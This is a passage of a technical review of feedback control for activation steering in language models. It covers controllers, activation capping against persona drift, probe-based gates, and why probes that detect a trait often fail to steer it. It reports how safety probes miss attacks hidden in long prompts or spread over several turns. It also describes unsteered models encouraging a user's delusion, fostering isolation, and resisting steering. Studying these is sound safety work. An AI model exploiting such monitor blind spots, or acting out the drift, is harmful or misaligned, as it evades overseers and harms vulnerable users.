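| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4% | 58% | 1.0% | 56% |
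| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.2% | 33% | 2.0% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.7% | 54% | 1.3% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.0% | 63% | 1.5% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.0% | 67% | 0.0% | 76% |

Activation-LQR does better than the simpler controller, Setpoint-PID, on the Llama and Qwen models but worse on both Gemma models. Planning therefore seems to help overall, but not reliably. Distinct word pairs are only a rough measure of quality, since nonsense can be varied. Setpoint-PID is also riskier on small models. In the main toxicity test, its perplexity rose from 8.9 to 192 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 9.0 to 376 on Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with 11.9 and 22.4 for Activation-LQR.

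### Truthfulness results

Skifstad and colleagues also steered models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. One judge model rated whether each answer was true, and another rated whether it was informative. The score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving evasive answers. The table gives this score, with MMLU accuracy in brackets. ODESteer is a rival method that derives its edits from a differential equation.

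| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.6 (51.9%) | 46.2 (64.7%) | 53.2 (78.8%) |
| ODESteer | 63.5 (52.9%) | 62.4 (59.6%) | 71.6 (78.1%) |
| Setpoint-PID | 58.3 (50.8%) | 63.0 (64.4%) | 61.5 (75.9%) |
| Activation-LQR | 67.8 (48.8%) | 63.6 (65.0%) | 76.3 (71.7%) |

On Qwen-2.5-14B, Activation-LQR raised the score by 23 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 points. ODESteer raised the score by 18 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point, so the best choice depends on how much the operator values general knowledge. Activation-LQR had a similar effect on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the score from 55.3 to 84.7 and lowering MMLU accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%. Surprisingly, steering towards truthfulness made the models worse at answering factual questions, possibly because the vector partly captures something specific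 to TruthfulQA, such as suspicion of trick questions.

This is more likely because the researchers built the vectors from true and false answers in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, then tested on the open-ended version, which contains the same questions. Averaging over hundreds of questions limits how much the vectors can memorize individual answers, and the rival methods used the same data, but the gains may not be as large on other questions. The paper's results for PID-AcT don't help settle this, because its truthfulness scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B are identical, including the error margins, which is probably a copying error.

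### The missing baseline

Feedback at every layer also slows the model down. On Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR generated 34 tokens per second, compared with 47 for the unsteered model and 48 for vector addition. Skifstad and colleagues' main tables don't establish that feedback gives a clearly better trade-off than a constant, which would justify the slowdown, because they show only one tuned setting for each rival method. Each method was tuned for its main score and for varied text, with MMLU and perplexity used only as checks afterwards. A weaker constant might have reduced toxicity slightly less while avoiding most of the 18- or 19-point drop in MMLU that vector addition caused.

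Their vector addition also acts on only some layers, while Activation-LQR acts on all of them. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, a constant strength did nearly as well as a varying one once it acted at every layer. The most informative comparison would therefore keep Activation-LQR's vectors, K v, at every layer and replace the measured gap with its average over the training prompts. Any advantage Activation-LQR still had over this version would have to come from the feedback.

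## Feedback control across tokens and conversation turns

A controller that works only across layers restarts at every token. To hold a trait steady over a whole conversation, a controller has to keep measuring as the text grows. Some controllers react only to the current activation. Others also store past errors. This lets them correct a persistent shortfall, such as the fading of DIAL's effect over ten turns, but it adds new ways to fail.

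### Measuring persona drift

The best-documented memoryless controller keeps a chat model close to its usual helpful persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for that persona by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each model answered 240 questions as each character, under five different instructions. They used a language model to filter out the answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each character.

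Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar main direction in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default persona was close to the evaluators. For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, the default persona's mean vector minus the characters' mean vector, which they call the Assistant Axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but treats it only as a measuring scale, because other directions could also separate the assistant from its roles.

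Lu and colleagues then measured how far models drift along the axis. A second language model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The lowest scores followed messages in which the user pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress.

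The content of the user's latest message predicted the score of the next reply fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. Part of the prediction may come from recognizing the subject, because a message about grief usually belongs to a therapy-like conversation. If their conclusion holds, a controller gains little from tracking errors from earlier turns, since the next message can make them irrelevant.

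Language models played both sides of these conversations, and simulated users drift too. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found that simulated users' activations moved away from the user role as turns accumulated. Fifteen turns may also be too few to reveal drift in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some.

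### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues limit the drift with a rule they call activation capping:

h' = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If the score v · h is above τ, the rule does nothing. Otherwise it adds enough of v to raise the score to τ. In the two-number politeness example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 4, the sentence at (2, 1) has a score of 2.0. The rule adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves it to (3.2, 2.6), where the score is 4.0. The sentence at (5, 5) has a score of 7.0, so it does not move. Although the rule is called a cap, it sets a minimum score. It works like proportional feedback with a gain of 1 that can only raise the score.

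To choose the threshold, the researchers collected scores from 912,000 default-persona and role-play responses. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between harm and capability. They also tried blocks of adjacent layers at different depths. The best settings applied the cap at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

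On 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a harmful request, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may be a little worse on new prompts. The main comparison is with unsteered models, not with a tuned constant push.

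The evidence that capping prevents harm from gradual drift is more limited, because it comes from a few individual conversations. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI sentience. Unsteered Qwen encouraged the belief, while the capped model hedged. In another, a user withdrew from other people. Unsteered Qwen offered itself as a permanent companion, while the capped model suggested contact with others. Replaying the same user messages to both models makes the comparison cleaner, but a real user would have responded differently to the capped replies.

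A short reminder in the conversation may have much of the same effect as a controller for persona drift. *ContextEcho* inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens, which largely restored the usual assistant style. A controller should have to outperform this reminder, which requires no access to activations.

### Why a floor disturbs ordinary replies less

Constant steering strong enough to correct a drifted reply shifts every other reply by the same amount. If ordinary replies score 9, 10 and 12 on some axis and a drifted reply scores 4, steering that raises the drifted reply to 10 also raises the ordinary ones to 15, 16 and 18.

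| Reply | Score before steering | After a constant push of 6 | With a floor at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Drifted | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Both methods bring the drifted reply to 10. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' approximation, the damage from a small push grows with the square of the push's size. The squared push on the ordinary replies averages 36 under constant steering and 0.33 with the floor, so constant steering would do about a hundred times as much damage to them.

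However, Lu and colleagues' threshold is within the normal range. It is the 25th percentile of scores in their mixed collection, close to the average for ordinary assistant responses, so many of those responses must fall below it. The cap probably does little harm because most of them fall only slightly below it and so get only a small push.

The two threshold rules in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* differ in how far they move a token that falls below the threshold. One moves it to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the threshold, so that a token 0.5 below ends up 0.5 above. The reflecting rule preserved capability best, while fixed addition lowered scores on all three capability tests, even at its tuned setting. Small changes in layer or strength also made the results of fixed addition much worse.

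The target rule usually preserved capability too, but not when it steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty. On that model, neutral text scored around or below the honesty threshold, so the rule kept steering text unrelated to honesty. An operator should therefore check how neutral text scores on each model before setting its threshold.

### Projection into a permitted region

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, let the operator set both a lower and an upper limit. They train a probe at each layer to predict an attribute, such as the probability that the text is toxic. If the current token's activation scores outside the permitted range, the method adds the smallest push that brings it back to the nearest edge:

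push = (score at the edge − w · x) w / ‖w‖²

Here x is the activation and w holds the probe's weights. With w = (3, 4), a sentence whose activation is (2, 1) scores 10. If the lower limit is 20, the push is (20 − 10) × (3, 4) / 25 = (1.2, 1.6), which moves the activation to (3.2, 2.6). Capping moved it to the same point because the two rules do the same thing at a lower limit. Cheng and Amo Alonso solve for each layer separately, whereas Activation-LQR plans ahead.

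The method guarantees that the layer's probe score will be within the permitted range immediately after the activation is adjusted. This follows from how the adjustment is calculated, so it would hold even if the probe were useless. The guarantee doesn't extend to the generated text. That would require, among other things, a probe that is correct for every activation the model can reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge is rarely the case.

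Stricter limits on toxicity and negative sentiment steadily reduced both, though even the strictest setting didn't eliminate either. The method had more control over language and could move the output all the way from English to Spanish. But when Cheng and Amo Alonso tried the Spanish setting on unfamiliar kinds of English text, the results depended on the model. The table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, as estimated by a separate classifier.

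| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training text | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. The probes had learned only to distinguish English from Spanish, so they could classify an activation as Spanish even when it didn't lead to Spanish text.

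### A robot controller with memory

The clearest example of a controller that remembers past errors steers robots. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, published in June 2026, works with models that take camera images and an instruction and output arm movements. The researchers selected ten neurons associated with words such as "up" and "forward". Constant steering sets all ten to the same fixed value throughout a task. The controller recalculates that value at every time step from the error e, the target height or speed minus the measured one:

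strength = 4 e(t) + 0.5 × (sum of errors so far) + [e(t) − e(t−1)]

The researchers kept the strength between 0 and 20 because stronger interventions made the robot fail more often. The target was either twice the arm's starting height or a speed of 30 cm/s. The results in the table are averages over four groups of simulated tasks.

| Method | Height (m) | Tasks completed, height steering | Speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed, speed steering |
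|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 | 71.4% |
| Constant, 5 | 0.79 | 70.8% | 14.4 | 71.6% |
| Constant, 10 | 0.79 | 71.3% | 14.1 | 57.9% |
| Constant, 20 | 0.76 | 27.4% | 12.3 | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 0.79 | 71.0% | 14.3 | 72.5% |

The controller avoided the failures that a constant strength of 20 caused, but it hardly changed the robot's height or speed. A constant strength of 5 did about as well in both respects. These averages are weak evidence that feedback helps, because not steering the robot at all also preserves its success rate.

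The controller may have steered very weakly. The average speed was about 16 cm/s below the target. If the error were measured in cm/s, multiplying it by 4 would immediately put the strength at its limit of 20, and the robot would have failed almost every task, as it did under a constant strength of 20. The error was therefore probably on a smaller scale. In meters per second, the first term would be 0.64 and 20 steps of accumulated error would add 1.6, for a total of about 2.2, which is less than half of the weakest constant strength in the table.

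The results were better on a second set of tasks, BridgeData V2. Height was measured by how long and how far the arm stayed above a threshold. The controller raised this measure from 39 to 47, about the same as constant steering at strength 20. It completed 46% of tasks, compared with 12.5% for constant steering and 40% without steering. When steering speed, the controller completed 45.8% of tasks but raised the average speed only from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s, while constant steering reached 25.2 cm/s and completed 14.9%. The comparison included no other constant strength, and the first set of tasks had already shown that 20 was too strong.

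The researchers also trained a second controller for each task by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both steering and completing the task. It completed 73.9% of the first set of tasks with height steering and 76.1% with speed steering. Training on the tasks could account for much of that gain.

### What a robot can measure and a chatbot often can't

A simulator or sensor can provide a robot arm's height in meters after every movement. This measurement doesn't come from the activations that the controller changes, so steering can't raise the reading unless the arm moves. The target also has a clear meaning, since an arm that is 20 cm too low has the same error in every task.

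A few properties of text, such as length, language and repetition, can be measured directly. For politeness or honesty, the operator usually has to choose between a probe and a second language model as a judge. The probe is fast, but it reads the model's activations, so steering can shift its reading without changing the text. A judge reads only the text, but it needs at least a phrase and often a whole reply, so its score comes after the model has written the words that needed correcting.

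### Delay

Such delays already occur in steered models. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that steering an English prompt towards Spanish sometimes took several tokens to work, and they recommend their method more for preventing an unwanted attribute than for removing one already present. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a large model sometimes returns to its task while steering continues.

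Other steering effects appear within a single turn. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) switched a character between cool and warm from one turn to the next by steering a single neuron. Three raters judged that the replies followed 18 to 21 of the 24 planned switches, compared with 7 to 9 when steering a random neuron. For a trait like this, a controller that updates once per turn may be fast enough.

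A feedback controller can receive measurements late even when its steering acts quickly. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts into claiming consciousness, and applied capping only while the model processed its own replies. The model's scores on those replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis, but its scores on the user's messages were almost the same as without capping. This suggests that the axis describes the user during user messages. A controller should therefore ignore readings from those messages, but then it has no measurement between the end of one reply and the start of the next.

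The persona itself can persist across that gap. In a second small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited only the cached activations of the assistant's past replies, shifting them towards the assistant end. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts before the edit and a language model every time afterwards. Capping that starts late in a conversation may therefore have to keep counteracting earlier replies in the cache.

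Control theory predicts that a delay can make an otherwise good controller oscillate. Suppose each correction has a lasting effect, and a controller with a gain of 1 starts with a gap of 1 from its target. With an up-to-date reading, it closes the gap in one turn. If the reading is one turn old, the gap goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and repeats, because the controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed. With the same delay and a gain of 0.25, the gap goes 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 and dies away. Delays have been observed, but this kind of oscillation across conversation turns is still a prediction.

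### Corrections that accumulate at the limit

An upper limit on steering strength causes problems for a controller that adds up past errors, because the total can keep growing after the strength reaches the limit. Control engineers call this integral windup.

Suppose a controller sets its steering strength equal to the running total of the error, up to a maximum of 3. A user asks for an extended role-play, and even at full strength the trait stays 2 units below its setpoint for ten turns, so the total reaches 20. The user then changes the subject, and full strength now puts the trait 1 unit above the setpoint. The total falls by 1 per turn, so the controller keeps steering at full strength for 17 more turns, until the total is back down to 3.

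The usual remedy is to stop the total from growing while the strength is at its limit. If the controller in this example held its total at 3, it would start reducing the strength after one turn. It could also drop each error after a fixed number of steps or clear the total when the subject changes.

The robot controller's targets could cause windup because both were beyond anything the unsteered robot reached, so the error could stay positive for the whole task. With a steady height error of 1 meter, the formula gives a strength of 4 plus 0.5 for each step, which reaches the limit of 20 after 32 steps of a run that can last 900. The controller's high success rate suggests that it didn't stay at the limit for long, possibly because the researchers gave it a control horizon of 20 steps. Windup in steered models is therefore a prediction, though it follows directly from the formula. Activation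 capping can't cause windup because it doesn't keep a running total of the error.

### Switching around a threshold

A rule that applies a large push just below a threshold and none just above it can switch on and off from one token to the next. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the target is 6.4. A token at 3.9 moves to 6.4 while a token at 4.1 doesn't move, so the token that started 0.2 lower ends up 2.3 higher. Capping would move the first token only to 4.0, and reflection would move it to 4.1. Both pushes shrink to zero at the threshold, so crossing it makes little difference.

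Beckmann and Butlin note that scores on the Assistant Axis fluctuate from token to token, so the conditions for rapid switching exist. In the multi-turn tests of the two threshold rules, the target rule also produced more repetition than the reflecting rule. Switching could be the cause, but so could the target rule's larger pushes. Nobody has yet shown that switching itself damages steered text, so this too remains a prediction from control theory.

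Thermostats avoid constant switching by using two thresholds, one for turning on and a higher one for turning off. The same method would fix the earlier politeness rule, whose readings alternated between 2.0 and 4.5. If the rule turned steering on below 4 but off only above 5, steering would stay on and the reading would settle at 4.5. However, steering may continue longer than necessary when the conversation changes.

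## How feedback fails when the measured feature changes meaning

A feedback controller that reads activations can only hold a number at its setpoint. This controls the model's behavior only if the third premise holds, that the number keeps measuring the same thing while the context changes and steering is on. After the chakras conversation in Lampinen and colleagues' work, a factuality reading and the effect of a steering vector both reversed. These two reversals cause different failures, and one is much harder to notice than the other.

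### Two kinds of reversal

Suppose an operator wants to raise a model's honesty from 0 to 2 on some scale. At each step, the controller adds a lasting push equal to half the remaining gap. If each push raises honesty by its full amount, honesty rises to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75.

In the first case, the controller reads and pushes along the same direction, but the conversation has reversed the direction's meaning, so moving along it makes the answers less honest. In the second case, the controller correctly measures the honesty of the text itself, but the push has the opposite of its intended effect.

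| Step | Case 1: reading | Case 1: honesty | Case 2: honesty (also the reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −1.75 | −4.75 |
| Later | Settles at 2 | Settles at −2 | Keeps falling until a limit stops it |

In case 1, the reading approaches the setpoint just as it would in a working controller, so the controller's records don't show the failure. A constant push of 2 would do the same damage, but it wouldn't produce a reading that suggests the steering is working. In case 2, each correction makes the gap 1.5 times as large, and the controller responds by pushing harder. This is worse than fixed steering, but the growing gap is visible in the measurements.

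Nguyen and colleagues define the error in activation space, as in case 1, while the robot controller in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses an external measurement such as height, as in case 2.

### Directions that detect a trait but don't control it

A reading can also reach its target while the behavior stays the same. *RAPTOR* (2026), which presents a method for training probes, shows how easily a reading can be moved. At each layer, the method calculates the push that takes the probe's estimated probability of a trait to 99.99% or 0.01%. It hit the target in every case. The median push for each task was about 4 to 12 units, but the largest was 249. Like Cheng and Amo Alonso's guarantee, this result applies only to the reading, so the paper used a separate language model to judge the text.

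The best-documented mismatch between detection and control concerns invented facts. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and similar questions about real things. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. The difference-in-means direction also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model less likely to decline the question and more likely to invent an answer. A controller that used this direction to both measure and steer would fail as in case 1, even in a short conversation.

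Galeone and colleagues built a second detector from the words that typically open cautious and confident answers. Steering with it lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The two detectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.11, so different directions can detect the same thing. Rotating the second detector by 15° towards a direction that makes the model decline worked better. On 30 questions about subtler inventions, such as a fictional treaty, the model declined 60% of the time instead of 13%.

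For output format, by contrast, one direction both detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code marks and stopped it from doing so. A useful test for whether a behavior works like this was whether the direction that changes it also detects it. Galeone and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which was close to 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented facts. The angle between separately built detection and control directions was less useful, because it didn't predict which behaviors would work like this. Most of their experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

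Two broader studies found little control along probe directions:

- Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong trivia answers in seven models at six steering strengths. None of the 42 combinations corrected a single answer. The researchers can't tell whether the direction was wrong or the intervention badly set, since they steered only one layer at one position. The test was also demanding, because a push can't supply a fact that the model never learned.
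- Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models at eight stages of training. Probes read the target variable almost perfectly throughout, but pushing along the probe direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage, and was harmful in four early ones. Xun also steered only one site, so other vectors or a wider intervention might have worked.

The sign of a probe's weight on a feature is an equally poor guide to the sign of the effect of steering that feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared two probes that weighted the same features but read different summaries of the activations. Their weights had opposite signs in 108 of 361 cases, although the measured steering effect was the same for both.

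Better training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) started with a probe that could predict whether an answer would be correct, then tried seven ways of finding a direction that would make more answers correct. None improved accuracy consistently. One, which used reinforcement learning, raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

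This problem is a reason to measure and steer along different directions rather than abandon probes. If the two directions are nearly at right angles, adding the steering vector barely changes the probe reading directly, so a later change in the reading is better evidence of a real effect. Such pairs may be common. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.09 between probe directions for values and the contrast directions meant for steering.

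The best layer for steering a feature may also differ from the best layer for reading it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering usually worked best before the layer where a probe read the feature most clearly, although one model was an exception. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), two layers of a Qwen model detected empathy equally well, but steering succeeded 75% of the time at one and 58% at the other.

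### Probes in long and unfamiliar contexts

A probe that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on short requests and on requests buried in very long prompts full of code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
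|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention over a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The worst result is due to averaging, because a request that takes up 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes about 0.1% of the average. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times as much compute. The sliding-window probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, because it takes the highest score from any ten consecutive tokens.

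A steering controller that reads one token at a time doesn't have this dilution problem, so we can infer little about it from the 99% figure. The results for conversations are more relevant. The sliding-window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations.

Other work suggests that the information often remains in the activations but changes form. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes to predict whether long answers were correct. The probes did well when trained and tested on the same kind of task, but much worse when the task changed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicting success had an AUC of 0.64 when a 20-billion-parameter model reasoned at length, while a small neural network reading the same activations had 0.76. But the neural network was worse than the linear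 probe at predicting exact success rates, so a more flexible probe isn't a general solution.

Changing the model can also reverse what a detector's score means. On Galeone and colleagues' second detector, real things scored 23 units higher than invented ones before Gemma's instruction tuning and 50 units lower afterwards. Operators should therefore recheck their detectors after every model update.

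A probe can keep working after some kinds of change to the prompt. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had mixed up which item belonged to which entity. In six models, the probes, without retraining, still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. These changes leave the task the same, whereas a role-play can change which answer the model is supposed to give.

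Even an accurate probe may measure something that the model isn't using. In *When Context Changes* (2026), conversations repeatedly updated a value, and a probe recovered the latest one in about 90% of them. The probe has its own trained weights, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model's answer contained the latest value. A controller that relied on this probe could find no error while the model gave an outdated answer.

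### Probes on steered activations

Steering moves activations away from the examples a probe learned from. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish steered from unsteered activations in Llama 3.1 8B. These probes became more accurate as the steering got stronger, even with the activations' length held constant.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) gives a formula for how detectable a push is, assuming that ordinary activations follow a bell-shaped distribution:

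signal-to-noise ratio = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here α is the steering strength, v is the steering vector and Σ describes how much ordinary activations vary in each direction. Suppose activations vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A push of size 1 gives a ratio of 0.5 in the first direction and 2 in the second. The same strength can therefore produce an ordinary activation or an unusual one, depending on the direction of v.

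A probe can still work on unusual activations, but its accuracy on unsteered text no longer guarantees that it will. In a favorable example, *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steered models playing economic games and scored the steered activations with a probe. In the ultimatum game, the scores rose with the steering target, which could be an arithmetic result of the steering itself. In the other game, however, risky choices scored higher than safe ones at every target level, which suggests that the probe's scores still carried information about the choice.

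An operator can run the same check by collecting steered answers at several strengths, having people or a language model label them for the behavior, and testing whether the probe still separates the labels at each strength. Pooling answers across strengths would hide a probe's failure, because stronger steering can raise both the probe's reading and the rate of the behavior even if the probe is useless for comparing answers steered at the same strength.

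### What each safeguard can detect

| Safeguard | Case 1: the reading has reversed | Case 2: the push has reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on long chats and role-play | Helps in contexts like those tested | Helps only if the calibration includes steering |
| Separate check of the text | Detects it after some text exists | Detects it after some text exists |
| Trial push, measured by the same probe | Misses it | Not applicable |
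| Trial push, measured in the output | Detects it if the next tokens reveal the trait | Detects it if the next tokens reveal the trait |
| Limit on strength | Rarely reached | Limits the damage |
| Less steering in unfamiliar contexts | Helps if the context looks unfamiliar | Helps if the context looks unfamiliar |

Calibration on varied contexts is worthwhile but has limits. Lampinen and colleagues trained a factuality probe on opposite-day prompts, but it still reversed in other role-plays. They also tried an unsupervised method, which looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions. It was less reliable, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

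**A separate check of the text** addresses case 1 because it doesn't use the misleading direction. Running a second language model on every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Kramár and colleagues run one only when the probe is uncertain. Running it on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone.

Checking only uncertain readings is risky for a feedback controller. In case 1 the reading is close to its setpoint and looks normal, so the operator would never check it. The operator should also check some replies at random, and perhaps all replies that needed unusually strong steering. *Legible Failures* uses a comparison that takes less work, steering only when the answer decoded by the probe differs from the model's own. This improved accuracy in all eight models, but it requires a task with a definite answer that the probe can decode and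 the model can state.

**A trial push** tests the sign of the response. In case 2, a trial push of 0.2 would lower honesty by 0.2, and the controller could then reverse its pushes or stop. In case 1, the same trial would raise the probe's reading by 0.2, so the operator has to measure the output instead of relying on the probe. Next-token probabilities work well if a few tokens express the trait. A judge's scores are noisier. If their standard deviation across replies is 0.5, the operator needs about 25 trial replies for an effect of 0.2 to be two standard errors from zero.

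Predicting the direction of a side effect without a trial would save work, but it is difficult. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the size of a side effect depends mostly on the behavior affected, while its direction depends on how that behavior interacts with the one being steered. An operator therefore can't assume that a behavior will shift in the same direction whenever a different behavior is steered.

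**A limit on strength** stops the total push in case 2 from growing indefinitely. With a limit of 3, honesty would settle at −3, still worse than its starting value of 0. The limit is therefore more useful for detecting the failure than for fixing it. If the gap keeps growing as the strength rises, the controller should stop and test the sign. The limit would have no effect in case 1, where the total push never exceeds 2.

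### Steering less on unfamiliar prompts

COBRAS, which Dalili and colleagues published in July 2026, includes the most developed gate for unfamiliar prompts. It takes activations from examples with and without the desired trait and fits a Schrödinger bridge between the two groups. The bridge describes the most likely way for randomly drifting activations to get from one group to the other. To steer, COBRAS moves an activation towards nearby examples with the trait and away from nearby examples without it.

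Fitting the bridge also gives each example a weight, φ for those without the trait and ψ for those with it. For a new prompt with activation x, the gate calculates

support(x) = [sum of φⱼ K(x, hⱼ)] × [sum of ψᵢ K(x, hᵢ)]

K(x, h) = exp(−d(x, h)² / 2b)

The first sum runs over the examples without the trait and the second over those with it. The distance d is the angle between two activations, and b determines how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Support is high only if the prompt is close to examples from both groups.

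The gate then compares the prompt with a set of familiar reference prompts. If r is the fraction of them that have more support than the new prompt, the gate multiplies the steering strength by

g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

With p = 0.7, a prompt with less support than 60% of the reference prompts gets full steering. One with less support than 85% of them gets half, and one with less support than all of them gets none. Familiar prompts also lose some steering. If their ranks are spread evenly, 70% get full steering and the rest get half on average, so the overall average is 85% of full steering, which is what Dalili and colleagues measured.

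The steering was built from TruthfulQA and tested to see whether it harmed performance on other tasks. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The simpler nearest-neighbor gate measures only the distance to examples without the trait.

| Method | Truthful and informative | Math (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Difference in means | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
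| Difference in means, nearest-neighbor gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS, no gate | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS, support gate (p = 0.8) | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

Both gates restored nearly all the lost accuracy and kept most of the gain in truthfulness. The simple gate did this with an ordinary fixed vector, so an operator can benefit from it without the rest of COBRAS.

The separation was easier than it would be in ordinary use. The math and general-knowledge prompts included worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts didn't, so the gate could partly rely on format. Two sets of trivia questions used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, and the gate separated these less clearly. At p = 0.7, it kept 50% of the steering on one set and 30% on the other, compared with 7% on math and none on general knowledge.

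The settings also matter. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the truthfulness score from 62.1% to 66.3% but lowered math accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6%. The nearest-neighbor gate was more sensitive to its setting. When Dalili and colleagues moved its cutoff from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of distances in the calibration data, math accuracy on Llama fell from 47.5% to 11.6%. They had calibrated this gate on questions with answers but applied it to questions alone, so the percentiles were misleading.

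The gate keeps its first value for the whole answer, so it misses a role-play that starts halfway through. Dalili and colleagues didn't test whether low support predicts reversals.

### When turning steering off is unsafe

Reducing steering on unfamiliar prompts assumes that the unsteered model behaves acceptably on them. This was true in Dalili and colleagues' tests, where math problems didn't benefit from steering for truthfulness, but it isn't true in every unfamiliar context. After the chakras conversation, unsteered Gemma answered none of the questions about chakras correctly, so turning steering off would not have corrected any answers. Similarly, if an operator steers against toxicity, an unfamiliar prompt may provoke toxic text.

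Dalili and colleagues warn that their gate doesn't guarantee safe behavior. Before choosing to turn steering off as the fallback, an operator should test how the unsteered model behaves in the kinds of context that trigger the fallback. If steering only adjusts style, turning it off usually matters little. If steering prevents harm, the fallback needs another safeguard, such as a check that withholds bad replies or a handover to a person.

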